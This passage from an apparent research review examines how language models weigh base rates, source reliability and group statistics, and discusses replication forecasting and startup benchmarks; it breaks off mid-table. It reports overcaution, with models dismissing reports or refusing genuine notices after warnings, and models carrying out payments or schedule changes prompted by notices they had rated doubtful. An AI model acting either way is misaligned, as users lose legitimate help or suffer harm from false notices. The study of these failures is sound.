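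Attributing a bad motive to Person X could explain the low ratings for fairness, but it explains the low ratings for accuracy poorly. The prompts asked about Person X's statement, and a prejudiced person can still state a correct probability. Vitali and Banaji think that putting both tasks in one conversation largely answers the objection. This shows that the same model gave both answers, but the model could still have attributed a motive to Person X that played no part in its own calculation. A more direct test would have Person X explain the statistics behind the claim. If the ratings stayed just as low, Person X's supposed motive would be a less convincing explanation.

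More recent evidence suggests that models are especially cautious with general statements about people. In *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026), twelve models agreed that most engineers are male but judged the sentence "Engineers are male" inaccurate and overreaching. The wording partly explains this, because the sentence can be read as a claim about all engineers. Almost all the models also rejected "Lions are male". Still, they rejected generalisations about people more often than the study's general rule for such sentences predicted.

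### Should group statistics count against an individual?

The case against Person X starts from the principle that people who have done the same thing deserve the same judgment. Cao and colleagues note that more than 150 national constitutions promise men and women equal treatment. No individual woman is responsible for the share of doctors who are men, which partly reflects past barriers to women. If employers need more evidence of competence from a woman than from a man, she has to do more to earn the same recognition, and the imbalance lasts longer. In criminal trials, it is also illegal to use a defendant's group membership to assess guilt, even if it would improve the estimate.

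Defenders of Person X can argue that beliefs should follow the evidence, and that group membership can be evidence. A doctor who ignored a patient's sex when judging a breast lump would worry too much about men and too little about women. Person X's remark is about probability and doesn't imply that women make worse doctors. Someone could accept it and still treat the man and woman alike. Critics can reply that people's estimates usually affect their behaviour, and that a woman may reasonably object to being doubted even when nobody acts on the doubt.

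The disagreement matters less when the evidence about the individual is strong. In the earlier example, a woman who has performed surgery has a 99.2% chance of being the doctor, so a visitor who assumes she is the nurse both insults her and misjudges the probabilities.

A norm against using information about people, meant to protect them from unfair treatment, can lead a model to disregard what they say. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) tested models on a game about two urns, in which Bayes' rule determines how far to trust a person's report. Adding any description of the person made the models more likely to decline to assess the report.

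### Asking a model about someone else's argument

Suppose a manager argues that a job applicant will probably leave within a year because most recent hires from the same university did. If a model calls the argument poor, the manager can't tell whether that rating reflects a statistical error or an objection to judging the applicant by a group. It is better to ask in separate conversations whether the estimate is accurate and whether it would be fair to act on it, and to request a step-by-step calculation with the first question. Vitali and Banaji's rating prompts allowed only four numbers and no explanation, so the models could not show such a calculation.

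Another check, which nobody appears to have tested on these problems, is to keep the numbers and change the subject, for instance to machine parts from two factories. If the model accepts the argument about the parts but calls the one about the applicant inaccurate, it should be able to name a relevant difference, such as a small sample or better evidence about the applicant. If it can't, its objection is probably moral, and the manager should weigh it as one. But a model's moral verdict may not be very informative. In the final experiment, Claude gave Person X's statement the lowest possible fairness rating in all 840 sessions, and ratings that uniformly low can't help anyone tell a careless use of group statistics from a careful one.

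## Sources that lie or invent statistics

When a reader can't check a claim, the relevant base rate is how often similar sources are right. A language model rarely has this figure. It may have to judge the credibility of a forwarded email, an analyst's estimate or a stranger's account with at most a few words about the source.

### What a stranger's report is worth

*Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* uses an urn game in which this question has an exact answer. One urn holds mostly red chips and the other mostly blue, in mirrored proportions. The model is given these proportions, the prior probability of each urn, and the colour of one chip drawn from one of the urns. Another participant then draws a chip from the same urn and announces its colour. The model rates the participant's reliability and gives its final probability for each urn.

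Let p be the share of red chips in the mostly red urn and q the probability that the participant reports truthfully. A report of "red" can come from a red chip truthfully reported or from a blue chip misreported, so:

likelihood ratio of a "red" report = (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)) / ((1 − p)q + p(1 − q))

If 70% of the chips are red and the participant is truthful 80% of the time, a report of a red chip has a ratio of 0.62/0.38, or 1.63. A red chip shown directly to the model has a ratio of 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. The report should therefore raise the probability of the mostly red urn from 50% to 62%, while the chip shown directly should raise it to 70%. When q is 50%, the ratio is 1 and the report should not change the probability.

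The participant did tell the truth 80% of the time, but the researchers kept this from the models, so a model that answered 70% or 90% made no mistake. A judge who is unsure about q can simply use an average guess, because the two probabilities in the formula change in a straight line with q. An average guess of 50% implies that strangers misreport the colour of a chip as often as they get it right. The models' answers in 660 sessions each were as follows:

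| Model | Treated the report as worthless (50%) | Chose a value in between | Trusted it fully (100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high effort | 30% | 63% | 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, high effort | 33% | 1% | 66% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73% | 27% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high effort | 23% | 77% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5, high effort | 0% | 98% | 2% |

The models that most often answered 50% explained that they had no track record for the participant. That is true, but they could have used the rate at which people report such things honestly, just as Kahneman and Tversky's subjects used the share of engineers when judging a man they knew nothing about. These models failed to recall a base rate they weren't given, rather than underweighting one, since nine of the ten model configurations combined their chosen reliability with the other evidence almost exactly as Bayes' rule requires.

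The prompt may have encouraged models to answer 50%. It defined that value as "no information", and the participant also said they were unsure how informative the chip was. Without the definition, models gave this answer less often, but still in 11.7% of sessions.

The participant's race, as described in the prompt, influenced Luna more than it should have. At high effort, Luna treated the report as worthless in 46% of sessions when the prompt described the participant as Black, and in 9% when it said white. When Luna did judge the report, it trusted the Black participant slightly more (85% compared with 81%).

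The researchers also warned Luna, at low effort, that the participant's reports were not always accurate. Such a warning should lower the estimate a little, and Luna's average did fall from 83% to 77% among the reports it judged. But the share of reports it dismissed outright rose from 13% to 37% for participants described as white and from 34% to 72% for those described as Black.

Feedback worked better in a longer version, where the researchers scored each stated reliability and revealed after every round whether the report had been true. Over twelve rounds, Luna's estimate rose from 51% to 76%. This followed Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary true report and one imaginary false one to the record. After eleven reports, 80% of them true, the rule gives 9.8/13, or 75%. Before any reports it gives 50%, so Luna's starting point is consistent with Bayes' rule, but it assumes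 that every level of honesty is equally common, which is a poor description of people. Opus 5's estimates started higher, between 79% and 90% depending on the description, and then fell. In ordinary use, a model often sees only one report from a source and gets no feedback, so its starting estimate determines its answer.

### "Someone said that"

Everyday claims, unlike problems about red and blue chips, have no known proportions. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) tested 15 model configurations on short scenes, each paired with a statement that might be true of the scene. A further sentence then made the statement more or less likely. For example, wet ground and umbrellas suggest rain, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby makes rain less likely. Half the prompts introduced the new sentence with "Here is something else you learned", and the rest with "Someone said that". Each configuration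 estimated the statement's probability with and without the new sentence, in separate conversations.

When the prompt presented the sentence as fact, all 15 configurations moved in the right direction, by an average of 16 to 29 percentage points. When the prompt attributed the sentence to "someone", the change was 2.0 to 8.9 points smaller in 13 of them.

Nobody knows how large the updates should have been, because the dataset records only their direction and Jhang makes no claim about their size. But if a listener thinks a report has a 79% chance of being true, and would keep the original estimate if it were false, the report should change the estimate roughly 79% as much as the established fact would. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol moved 25.3 points for facts and 19.9 for reports, which is the same ratio, so on average it responded as if "someone" were a fairly reliable source.

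Both models treated supporting and opposing reports inconsistently, which the average doesn't show. Sol moved 90% as far for reports that supported the statement, but only 67% as far for those that counted against it. OLMo-2, a small open model, did the reverse, moving about a third as far for supporting reports and just as far for opposing ones. No single estimate of the speaker's honesty fits either pattern. Both models also moved their estimates in the wrong direction more often for reports than for facts (11.7% against 9.2% of cases for Sol, and 22.1% against 16.3% for OLMo-2). Such a reversal makes sense only if the speaker is wrong more often than right, or if the remark reveals something besides its content.

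### A sound method with impossible numbers

An analyst who explains how they got an estimate deserves more trust than one who just gives a number, if the explanation holds up. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) tests whether models check the explanation. It uses workplace chats in which four sources disagree about a figure and someone asks the AI assistant for its best estimate. The chats concern a startup's customer retention, the return on an advertising campaign, and the prevalence of a disease. Only the analyst's message changes between versions of a chat.

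The barest version of the startup chat includes only the claim that the analyst ran a model and got 75% retention. A fuller version adds a sound method, based on 18 months of data from 2,400 accounts. Another keeps the method and adds a plausible 95% confidence interval (a range that reflects sampling error) of 72% to 78%. The impossible version keeps the method but narrows the interval to 74.97% to 75.03%, which would require about 8 million accounts. A specious version replaces the method with technical jargon that doesn't fit the question.

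The researchers asked six models which source they would rely on most. When the analyst disagreed with the other three sources, the models chose the analyst this often:

| Analyst's message | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Qwen 32B | OLMo 3.1 Think | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare claim | 14% | 30% | 23% | 7% | 9% | 36% |
| Sound method, no statistics | 74% | 92% | 97% | 62% | 98% | 97% |
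| Sound method, valid statistics | 93% | 98% | 99% | 78% | 99% | 100% |
| Sound method, impossible statistics | 90% | 90% | 84% | 76% | 100% | 98% |
| Specious method with statistics | 26% | 28% | 34% | 26% | 78% | 37% |

The models chose the analyst 76% to 100% of the time when the analyst cited impossible numbers, and 7% to 36% of the time when the analyst only stated the claim. The version with impossible numbers also described a sound method, which explains most of the difference. Compared with an identical description of the method without statistics, adding the impossible numbers raised how often Haiku and Qwen chose the analyst by 14 to 16 percentage points, hardly changed it for three other models, and lowered it by 13 points for Opus.

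Every model that identified the impossible interval should have rated the analyst as much less credible. Suppose 90% of analysts who describe such a method are careful and honest, and an impossible interval appears in 1% of their messages, perhaps through a typing error, and in 20% of messages from the rest. These figures are invented, but they illustrate the size of the effect. Prior odds of 9 to 1, multiplied by a likelihood ratio of 1/20, give odds of 9 to 20, so the chance that this analyst is careful and honest falls from 90% to 31%.

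Did the models recognise the problem? Pradhan and Goley showed them the analyst's message alone and asked for a statistical review. All six criticised every message, including the valid ones, so the researchers counted only reviews that named the actual flaw. The results differed greatly between subjects:

- All six models caught the impossible interval in the startup message at least 95% of the time.
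- For the disease message, five models pointed out that the correlation between two data sources was implausibly high in 75% to 97% of reviews. GPT-5.4 did so in 20%.
- In the advertising message, the p-value (the probability of a result at least this strong if the campaign had no effect) was lower than the design allowed. The models noticed this in 0% to 23% of reviews.

The advertising case is therefore weak evidence about whether models fail to use skills they have, because these models mostly lacked the skill. A reader who doesn't know the lower limit will naturally find a p-value of 0.00003 more impressive than one of 0.006.

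In the startup case, the models discounted the impossible statistics to some extent. Pradhan and Goley calculated the analyst's share of the sources' total influence on each model's estimate. For Opus, the share was 60% when the analyst gave only the method, 72% with valid statistics and 60% with impossible ones. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 followed the same pattern. These models gave the analyst no credit for the impossible interval, but they should have trusted the analyst less because of it.

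The disease case is the best evidence for the paper's main claim. Opus named the flaw in 96% of its isolated reviews, yet the analyst's influence was 84% with the impossible correlation, compared with 75% with a valid one and 74% with the method alone. Even here, listing a flaw as an objection is easier than deciding that it discredits the source, particularly for a model that objects to everything.

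Written reasoning shows the same gap. In one startup chat, the analyst put retention at 49%, while the other sources averaged about 82%. Sonnet called the analyst's interval suspiciously tight but still gave the analysis significant weight and estimated 52% to 55%. Tests of the internal activations of Qwen and OLMo suggest that these models often don't check whether numbers are possible. A simple classifier could use the activations to tell valid numbers from impossible ones when the model read the message alone, but it did little better than chance when the message was part of a chat.

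Pradhan and Goley conclude that prompts produce blanket scepticism instead of discernment. That fits Sonnet, whose trust in valid and impossible statistics fell about equally when it was told to verify that the numbers were consistent. It fits Opus less well, because the same instruction lowered its reliance on impossible statistics from 0.67 to 0.43 but on valid ones only from 0.68 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 means following the other sources and 1 means following the analyst. Asking for a separate review of each source before requesting an estimate might work even better, though the study didn't test this.

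### Are models too ready to believe people?

A source can also lie without leaving any trace in the text. Truth bias is the tendency to judge most statements honest, and *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans* (Markowitz and Hancock, 2024) found more of it in language models than in people. Across nearly 1,000 judgments, people called 59% to 64% of messages honest and were right 50% to 53% of the time. The models called 67% to 99% of messages honest.

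Later models showed the same tendency. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2025) found that o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek's R1 recognized true statements well but lies poorly. The paper calls this sycophantic, but believing a third person differs from agreeing with a user's own claims. A judge who expects most people to be honest would also produce these scores.

For example, suppose a judge accepts 90% of truths and catches 30% of lies. If half of 100 statements are lies, the judge gets 45 truths and 15 lies right and scores 60%. If only ten are lies, the judge gets 81 truths and 3 lies right and scores 84%. The table compares this judge with three others. The last row uses figures from an experiment with AI judges, reported in *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025).

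| Judge | Truths accepted | Lies caught | Score if half are lies | Score if one in ten is a lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 90% | 30% | 60% | 84% |
| Even-handed | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| AI judges in one experiment | 19.5% | 85.8% | 53% | 26% |

The even-handed judge is more accurate than the trusting one when truths and lies are equally common, but less accurate when lies are rare. A truth bias may therefore reflect a sensible estimate of the base rate of honesty. *Automated Trust* (Levine, 2026) describes a theory that most information is accurate enough, which would make trust a reasonable starting point. Tests with equal numbers of truths and lies can't settle whether a model is too trusting, because they penalise it for expecting the usual mix.

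However, like the system that always diagnosed the common disease, the judge who accepts every statement gets the highest score without catching any lies. Whether catching 3 lies in 100 statements justifies 9 false accusations depends on how harmful each kind of error is.

The defence is strongest when the text contains no useful evidence. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) asked people to argue in German or English for statements such as "camels store water in their humps". They counted an argument as deceptive if the writer believed the opposite, even if the statement was true. None of the usual verbal signs of lying were significantly related to deception in these texts. Given a simple prompt, the models labelled most of the texts truthful, often because the content was accurate, and their overall performance was near chance.

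If honest and deceptive texts look alike, a judge who thinks 90% of writers are honest should answer "truthful" every time. A judge who never considers lying would do the same, so a yes-or-no question can't distinguish them. Asking for a probability, or telling the judge what share of the texts are lies and varying that share, would help.

Other results suggest that models don't have a stable, sensible estimate of how often people are honest. In the study by Velutharambath and colleagues, smaller models labelled more texts deceptive when asked to reason step by step, without a consistent gain in accuracy. Larger models went back to favouring "truthful". *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) had Gemini 1.5 Flash judge recordings of people. It called 71.7% of statements about friends honest, but judged that more than three quarters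 of the people questioned about cheating had cheated and lied about it.

An interrogation suggests a different reference class from a chat about friends, so some change in a model's judgments is reasonable, but being questioned doesn't make a person guilty. On one set of interviews, which people judge with over 70% accuracy, Gemini's accuracy fell to 15.9% when the mix of truths and lies matched real life. A model used to screen witnesses or insurance claims could therefore do more harm by flagging honest people as liars than by missing lies.

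### Acting on a notice the model distrusts

A sensible judgment of a source does little good if the model doesn't act on it. *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gave five models 196 false notices, such as requests for passwords or payments and announcements of changed schedules. Each model rated a notice's credibility from 1 to 7. The user then asked the model to do what the notice required, using simulated tools that could, for example, send payments and update calendars.

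The models often acted on a notice even after rating it 3 or lower. Gemini 3.6 Flash acted on 27% of such notices, and the other four, all small or mid-sized open models, acted on 63% to 99%. Asking for a rating first did help somewhat, since the rate of harmful actions across all the notices was an average of 15 percentage points higher without it.

The models acted on notices they distrusted partly because they were obeying the user. They acted on 67% of these notices when users requested the specific action, but only 27% when users forwarded the notice and asked the model to handle it appropriately. A direct request can also be evidence that the notice is real, since the user may know that it is. The models had no way to check, but an assistant that doubts a notice could at least ask the user.

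The stakes also mattered. When given no warning, Gemini refused every false request for credentials or payment, where a mistake is usually more harmful, but acted on 48% of the false notices about schedules, places and procedures, even though it rated those notices only 1.7 on average.

Kanaan and colleagues also tried warning the models about misinformation beforehand. This cut Gemini's harmful actions from 29% to 7%, but also cut its correct actions on genuine notices from 89% to 48%. The experiment had one genuine notice for every false one, so the warning blocked about two useful actions for each harmful one it prevented. If only 1 in 50 notices were false and the rates stayed the same, it would block about 90. Gemini was already refusing the requests that involved theft, so all the harm the warning prevented came from false notices about practical arrangements, where blocking that many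 useful actions may be harder to justify.

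## Published research: will a finding replicate?

The harm done by distrusting a source depends on how often such sources are wrong, and for most kinds of claim nobody has measured this. But researchers have repeated enough published social science studies to measure how often findings replicate, so we can compare a forecaster's probabilities for real claims with the outcomes of the replications.

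The largest count comes from SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme that began in 2019 with money from DARPA, the US military's research agency, and grew to 865 researchers. According to The New York Times (2026), the DARPA manager who proposed it wanted a kind of credit score for science that would show which results could support a policy. Testing any such score required many replications.

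### How many findings hold up

Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, began with a random sample of 3,900 papers published in 62 journals between 2009 and 2018. They made 1,500 of these eligible, started replications of 198 and finished 164, which tested 274 claims. The last steps weren't random, because someone had to have the time, money and skills to repeat each study. The median sample was 545 in the replications, compared with 206 in the originals. A typical replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as big as the original.

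By the usual criterion, a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original, 49.3% of papers and 55.1% of claims replicated. The figures differ because some papers contributed several claims. Twelve other criteria gave different answers for the same body of work, though not every criterion suited every paper:

| Criterion | What counts as success | Papers that replicated |
|---|---|---|
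| Meta-analysis | Old and new data together show the effect | 74.8% |
| Small telescopes | The new data don't rule out an effect that the original study could plausibly have detected | 69.3% |
| Bayesian meta-analysis | Old and new data together favour an effect, in a Bayesian calculation | 59.0% |
| Prediction interval | The new effect is within the range expected from the precision of both studies | 51.2% |
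| Subjective interpretation | The replicating team or the coordinators call it a success | 51.2% |
| Replication Bayes factor | The new data fit the original effect better than no effect | 49.5% |
| Significance and pattern | The new result is significant with the same pattern | 49.3% |
| Sceptical p-value | The new data would persuade someone who doubted the original | 48.6% |
| Correspondence test | Tests of difference and equivalence find the two effects alike | 44.8% |
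| Sum of p-values | The two one-sided p-values add up to less than 0.035 | 42.0% |
| Original confidence interval | The new effect is inside the original's 95% interval | 38.6% |
| Bayes factor | The new data alone favour an effect over none | 35.5% |
| Replication confidence interval | The original effect is inside the replication's 95% interval | 28.6% |

Meta-analysis gives the highest replication rate partly because it includes the original study, which had to be positive to enter the sample. The replication confidence interval gives the lowest rate partly because a replication fails by that criterion if it finds a much larger effect than the original, as well as if it finds no effect.

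The base rate of replication depends on the criterion used. *Critically Engaged Pragmatism* (Lee, 2026) describes a case in which researchers overlooked this. In an earlier psychology project, 39% of studies replicated according to the replicating teams, but 68% did when the original and new data were combined. Researchers trained a model on the teams' judgments, said it predicted replicability, and recommended it for improving confidence in findings. Lee argues that confidence in a claim depends on all the evidence, which is what the 68% figure measures, and that a model trained on the teams' judgments shouldn't be expected to predict whether a finding replicates in the combined data.

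A model's estimate that a finding has a 50% chance of replicating also doesn't necessarily mean the finding is 50% likely to be true. Two studies can agree because they share a flaw, and a sound result can fail to replicate by chance.

### Scoring a forecast

The Center for Open Science, the US nonprofit that coordinated SCORE's replications, based a public contest on outcomes it had not yet published. In this contest, the *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025), teams built automated systems that estimated each claim's probability of replicating. They could train on hundreds of earlier replications. For each new claim, they received its text, details of the article and, where available, the effect size and p-value. One claim was that people who see more conflict between their goals feel more pressed for time (p = 0.006).

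The contest used the Brier score, which also serves for forecasts of world events. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for a replication and 0 for a failure. Suppose a forecaster gives every claim the same probability c, and a share p of the claims replicate. The forecaster is off by 1 − c on the share p and by c on the rest, so:

Brier score = p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

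The term p(1 − p) is the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows the base rate exactly. The term (c − p)² is the penalty for getting the base rate wrong, so an error of 10 points adds 0.1², or 0.01, to the score. If c is 50%, the score is 0.25 whatever p is, so a forecaster who knows nothing can score 0.25 by always answering 50%.

The same penalty applies to forecasters who distinguish between claims. Adding 10 percentage points to every one of a forecaster's perfectly calibrated forecasts worsens the score by exactly 0.01. The penalty is equally small whether about half of claims are true or only 2% are, although a forecast of 12% in the second case is six times the true rate.

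A wrong base rate affects calibration. To measure discrimination alone, researchers use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (ROC-AUC), the same measure as in the study of hospital patients. Here it is the chance that a claim that replicated got a higher forecast than one that failed. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Suppose three claims that replicated got forecasts of 70%, 60% and 40%, and two that failed got 50% and 30%. Of the six pairs of one claim that replicated and one that failed, only the 40% and 50% pair is in the wrong order, so the ROC-AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. If we take 20 points off every forecast, the ROC-AUC is still 0.83, because the order hasn't changed.

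### Three rounds

The table draws on the Center for Open Science's accounts of the second and third rounds and on *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, a preprint about the first two rounds. Teams could submit up to three sets of forecasts, and the table uses each team's best set. The rows for the bottom and top fifths give the replication rates of the claims that teams rated lowest and highest.

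| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Claims | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Claims that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Teams that beat 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Median ROC-AUC | 0.53 | 0.66 | not reported |
| Replicated, bottom fifth | 4 points below the top fifth | 33% | 29% |
| Replicated, top fifth | 4 points above the bottom fifth | 78% | 61% |

In round 1, every team did worse than a program that always answers 50%. They didn't have the wrong base rate, since their forecasts centred on about 50% and 52% of the claims replicated. Their forecasts varied from claim to claim, but the variation had almost nothing to do with which claims held up. For forecasts that carry no information, the Brier score is:

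p(1 − p) + (average forecast − p)² + variance of the forecasts

If such forecasts typically differ from their average by 20 points, the variance adds 0.04 to the score, four times as much as a 10-point error in the base rate would add. Random numbers between 0 and 1 would score about 0.33 on average, and all ten teams did better than that.

The teams did much better in round 2. They now had the outcomes from round 1 to train on, and seven of the fifteen teams were new, so it is unclear what caused the improvement. The forecasts still overlapped heavily. Forecasts for claims that failed to replicate centred on about 50%, which is too high.

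The round 3 claims came from a different source, a replication project on health behaviour. The Center for Open Science suggests that the teams may have anchored on the replication rate from earlier rounds, which it says was about 10 points too high for the new claims. If so, they took their base rate from the wrong reference class.

The earlier rates were 6 and 9 points above the new one, so adopting either would worsen the score by between 0.004 and 0.008, and an error of 10 points would worsen it by 0.01. The fall in discrimination, the ability to tell strong claims from weak ones, had about as large an effect. By a rough calculation from the top and bottom fifths alone, this ability improved the score by about 0.02 in round 2 and 0.01 in round 3. The Center for Open Science thinks poor calibration mattered more than the drop in discrimination, but calibration covers more than the base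 rate. The claims with the highest forecasts replicated much less often than predicted, which suggests that the teams were also overconfident about those claims.

Over the whole contest, the inability to tell strong studies from weak ones did more harm than a wrong base rate. It explains nearly all the failure in round 1, and a wrong base rate explains at most part of the decline in round 3.

Even that part may be due to chance, because with 41 claims, a rate of 46% has a margin of error of about 15 points either way. Health-behaviour findings in general may replicate as often as the others, in which case the teams were right to expect about 54% and happened to draw a sample with a lower rate.

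The Center for Open Science has set 0.20 as the score that automated forecasts should consistently beat. A forecaster could score about 0.20 by sorting claims into two equal groups, one in which 72% replicate and one in which 28% do, and giving those probabilities. Using the correct base rate alone would not be enough, because a forecaster who gives every claim the same probability can't score below p(1 − p), where p is the share of claims that replicate. That minimum was about 0.25 in all three rounds.

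### Did any of the teams use language models?

The published results don't show which method each entry used. The round 1 announcement only lists language models, agents built on them and other machine learning as methods the teams might have used. The contest rules require teams to publish detailed descriptions of their methods at the end. Until those can be matched to the scores, the contest is evidence about automated forecasting, but it may not be evidence about language models.

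The direct evidence is thin. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) had models play the participants in 14 studies that researchers had already repeated with people, then checked whether the simulated answers showed the original effect. The best model had an F1 score of 77% and GPT-4o had 67%. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives that are found. These scores are less impressive than they sound because F1 depends on the base rate. If nine of 14 studies replicate, a program that always predicts replication gets 78%. The models were also never asked how often such findings replicate, so the results can't show whether they would use that figure.

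*SciPredict* (2026) asked models to predict the results of experiments in the natural sciences. The models were badly calibrated and, unlike human experts, couldn't tell which of their predictions were reliable. These were new experiments rather than replications, but the weakness is similar to the one in round 1, where the teams' more confident forecasts were hardly more accurate than their less confident ones.

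The Agency Fund's *Prediction Tournament*, which opens its first round in December 2026, may provide a clearer answer. Entrants will forecast the results of randomised trials in social science, with a separate division for reproducible methods.

Base-rate neglect is hard to detect in replication forecasts because the base rate is close to 50%. A judge who ignores it and starts from even odds will be nearly right by accident, just as the prior dropped out of Edwards's experiment because the two bags of chips were equally likely. Replication forecasts are better for detecting a judge who trusts whatever appears in a journal. A model that gave every claim in round 1 a 90% chance would have scored 0.39, worse than random numbers.

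None of these studies checked whether a model's forecasts for individual claims average out to the replication rate it gives when asked directly. SCORE's claims would now be a poor choice for that check, because their outcomes have been public since April 2026 and may be in a recent model's training data.

### People and older machines

SCORE also collected human forecasts in two ways. In Replication Markets, participants traded assets that paid out according to the replication results, and the price served as the forecast. In repliCATS, groups discussed each claim and the organisers combined their estimates. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* checks both methods against 37 replications. Each had a median ROC-AUC of 0.76. Median accuracy, the share of claims correctly classified as replicating or not, was 73% for the markets and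 68% for the groups. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) gives higher figures, 76% and 78%, but these come from each method's best-performing metric.

SCORE's three machine systems did much worse. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (*Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, 2026) designed them to predict how human experts would judge a claim. The systems matched the overall spread of the experts' judgments modestly well but failed to separate claims that replicated from claims that didn't. One would expect this result from a forecaster who knows roughly how many claims deserve a low score but not which ones.

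The human figure of 0.76 is not directly comparable with the 0.66 from round 2, because 0.66 belongs to the median team, each human figure pools the views of many people, and the sets of claims differ. The gap therefore doesn't show that people are still ahead. According to the preprint on the first two rounds, the best entries in round 2 matched or beat earlier attempts on the same claims, depending on the comparison. The best automated forecasts may therefore have caught up with people, at least on SCORE's claims.

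### Forecasting from the p-value alone

A much simpler method than any of these does surprisingly well. Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, forecast replications from the original p-value and the typical size of effects in the field, without looking at what the study was about. Their method is Bayes' rule with a carefully measured prior:

1. Estimate how common true effects of each size are in the field, correcting for journals' preference for significant results.
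2. Work out how likely an effect of each size was to produce the p-value in question, and update the estimate.
3. For each size, calculate the chance that a repeat would be significant in the same direction, and take the weighted average.

Suppose a study reports p = 0.05 and its estimate happens to be exactly right. A repeat of the same size would be equally likely to land above or below the significance threshold, so it would succeed half the time. But most results that just reach significance do so partly by luck and overestimate the true effect, so the chance of success is lower. Vu and Faridani put it at 25% in experimental economics, 22% in psychology, and 10% for social science experiments published in *Nature* and *Science*.

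On 70 studies with both kinds of forecast, the formula scored 0.216 and prediction markets scored 0.220 (lower is better). That gap could easily be chance, and the markets did better on the *Nature* and *Science* experiments (0.190 against 0.217). But the traders could read the papers and draw on years of experience, while the formula used only one number. The markets were also somewhat too optimistic about replication, so part of the traders' knowledge went to offsetting a base rate that was too high.

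A person who asks a chatbot about a finding can use this result by including the p-value and sample size along with the abstract. The planned size of the replication also matters. Vu and Faridani estimate that the larger samples in the replication projects they studied raised success rates by about a third compared with replications of the original size.

### Moving a base rate from one field to another

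Before SCORE had any results, Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2020), in *Are replication rates the same across academic fields?*, asked forecasters to predict the replication rate in each field. On average, they expected the highest rate in economics (58%) and the lowest in psychology and education (42% each). The observed rate was lowest in economics (42.5%) and highest in education (63.1%) among the six fields, and it was 49.0% in psychology. A forecast of 50% would have been more accurate for all three.

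The forecasters may have been less wrong than this suggests. The education figure is based on 13 papers and the economics figure on 24, and the differences among the six fields could easily be due to chance. *A meta-perspective on reproducibility and replication rates* (Villaseñor Agúndez and Nax, 2026) compared 31 replication projects and found that rates varied widely but had no robust association with field. When a field has only a dozen or so replications, the rate for social science as a whole is probably a better starting point than the field's own rate.

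Applying a trained model to a new field is riskier than applying a base rate from another field, because the model carries over both a base rate and what it has learned about the signs of a good study. Its training data may also come mostly from other fields. Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, trained trading programs on 402 replications, of which 252 were in psychology, 99 in economics and only five in education. *ML is useful for many things, but not for predicting scientific replicability* criticises a model trained on 388 papers and then used to rate more than 14,000, many from very different journals and subfields.

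If only the base rate has changed, the correction is easy:

new odds = old odds × (new prior odds ÷ old prior odds)

Suppose a model that learned from claims with a 55% replication rate gives a finding a 70% chance of replicating. Adjusting for the field's base rate lowers that estimate to 62% where 46% of findings replicate, and to about 17% where 10% do. The unadjusted 70% would be slightly too high in the first field and far too high in the second.

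The correction assumes that the same evidence changes the odds of replication by the same factor in both fields, and Vu and Faridani's results suggest that it may not. In their economics sample, moving from p = 0.05 to p = 0.01 raises the odds about twofold, from a 25% chance of replication to 40%. Among the *Nature* and *Science* experiments, it raises them nearly threefold, from 10% to 23%. Only replications in the new field can show how much its evidence differs, and many are needed. Even measuring a base rate near 50% to within 5 points takes about 380 replications, more than SCORE completed across all its fields.

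## Startup founders and business plans: due diligence where most cases fail

Ignoring the base rate does little harm when judging published findings, because about half of them replicate, but it does a great deal of harm when judging startups. Of young American companies that have raised some outside money, only about 2 in 100 become the kind of success that venture capitalists look for. These investors buy shares in many new companies and rely on a few big winners to pay for the rest. Due diligence, the checking they do before investing, is therefore largely a search for rare cases, and a language model that treats success as common will recommend far too many companies.

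### Nine models and 9,000 founders

*VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) tested nine language models on the career histories of 9,000 founders, most of whose companies started in the United States between 2010 and 2018. Each profile lists the founder's industry, education, earlier jobs, and any earlier company the founder sold or took public, but nothing from after the new company began. A company counts as a success if it was sold or went public at a value above $500 million, or raised more than $500 million. It counts as a failure if it raised between $100,000 and $4 million at the start and had no sale, listing or substantial further funding within eight years.

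A model could do well on such a test by recognising famous founders and recalling what happened to them, so the researchers removed names, places and dates. This cut the share of a sample of successful founders that DeepSeek-R1 could identify from 17.2% to 1.3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web, still identified about 15%.

Successful founders make up 9% of the benchmark but only 1.9% of the real market. Chen and colleagues included extra successful founders because results based on very few would be unstable. In the table, precision is the share of a model's picks who succeeded, and recall is the share of successful founders the model picked. The other columns are calculated from precision and recall.

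| Model | Share of founders picked | Precision | Recall | Likelihood ratio | Precision if 1.9% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% | 12.6% | 69.1% | 1.5 | 2.7% |
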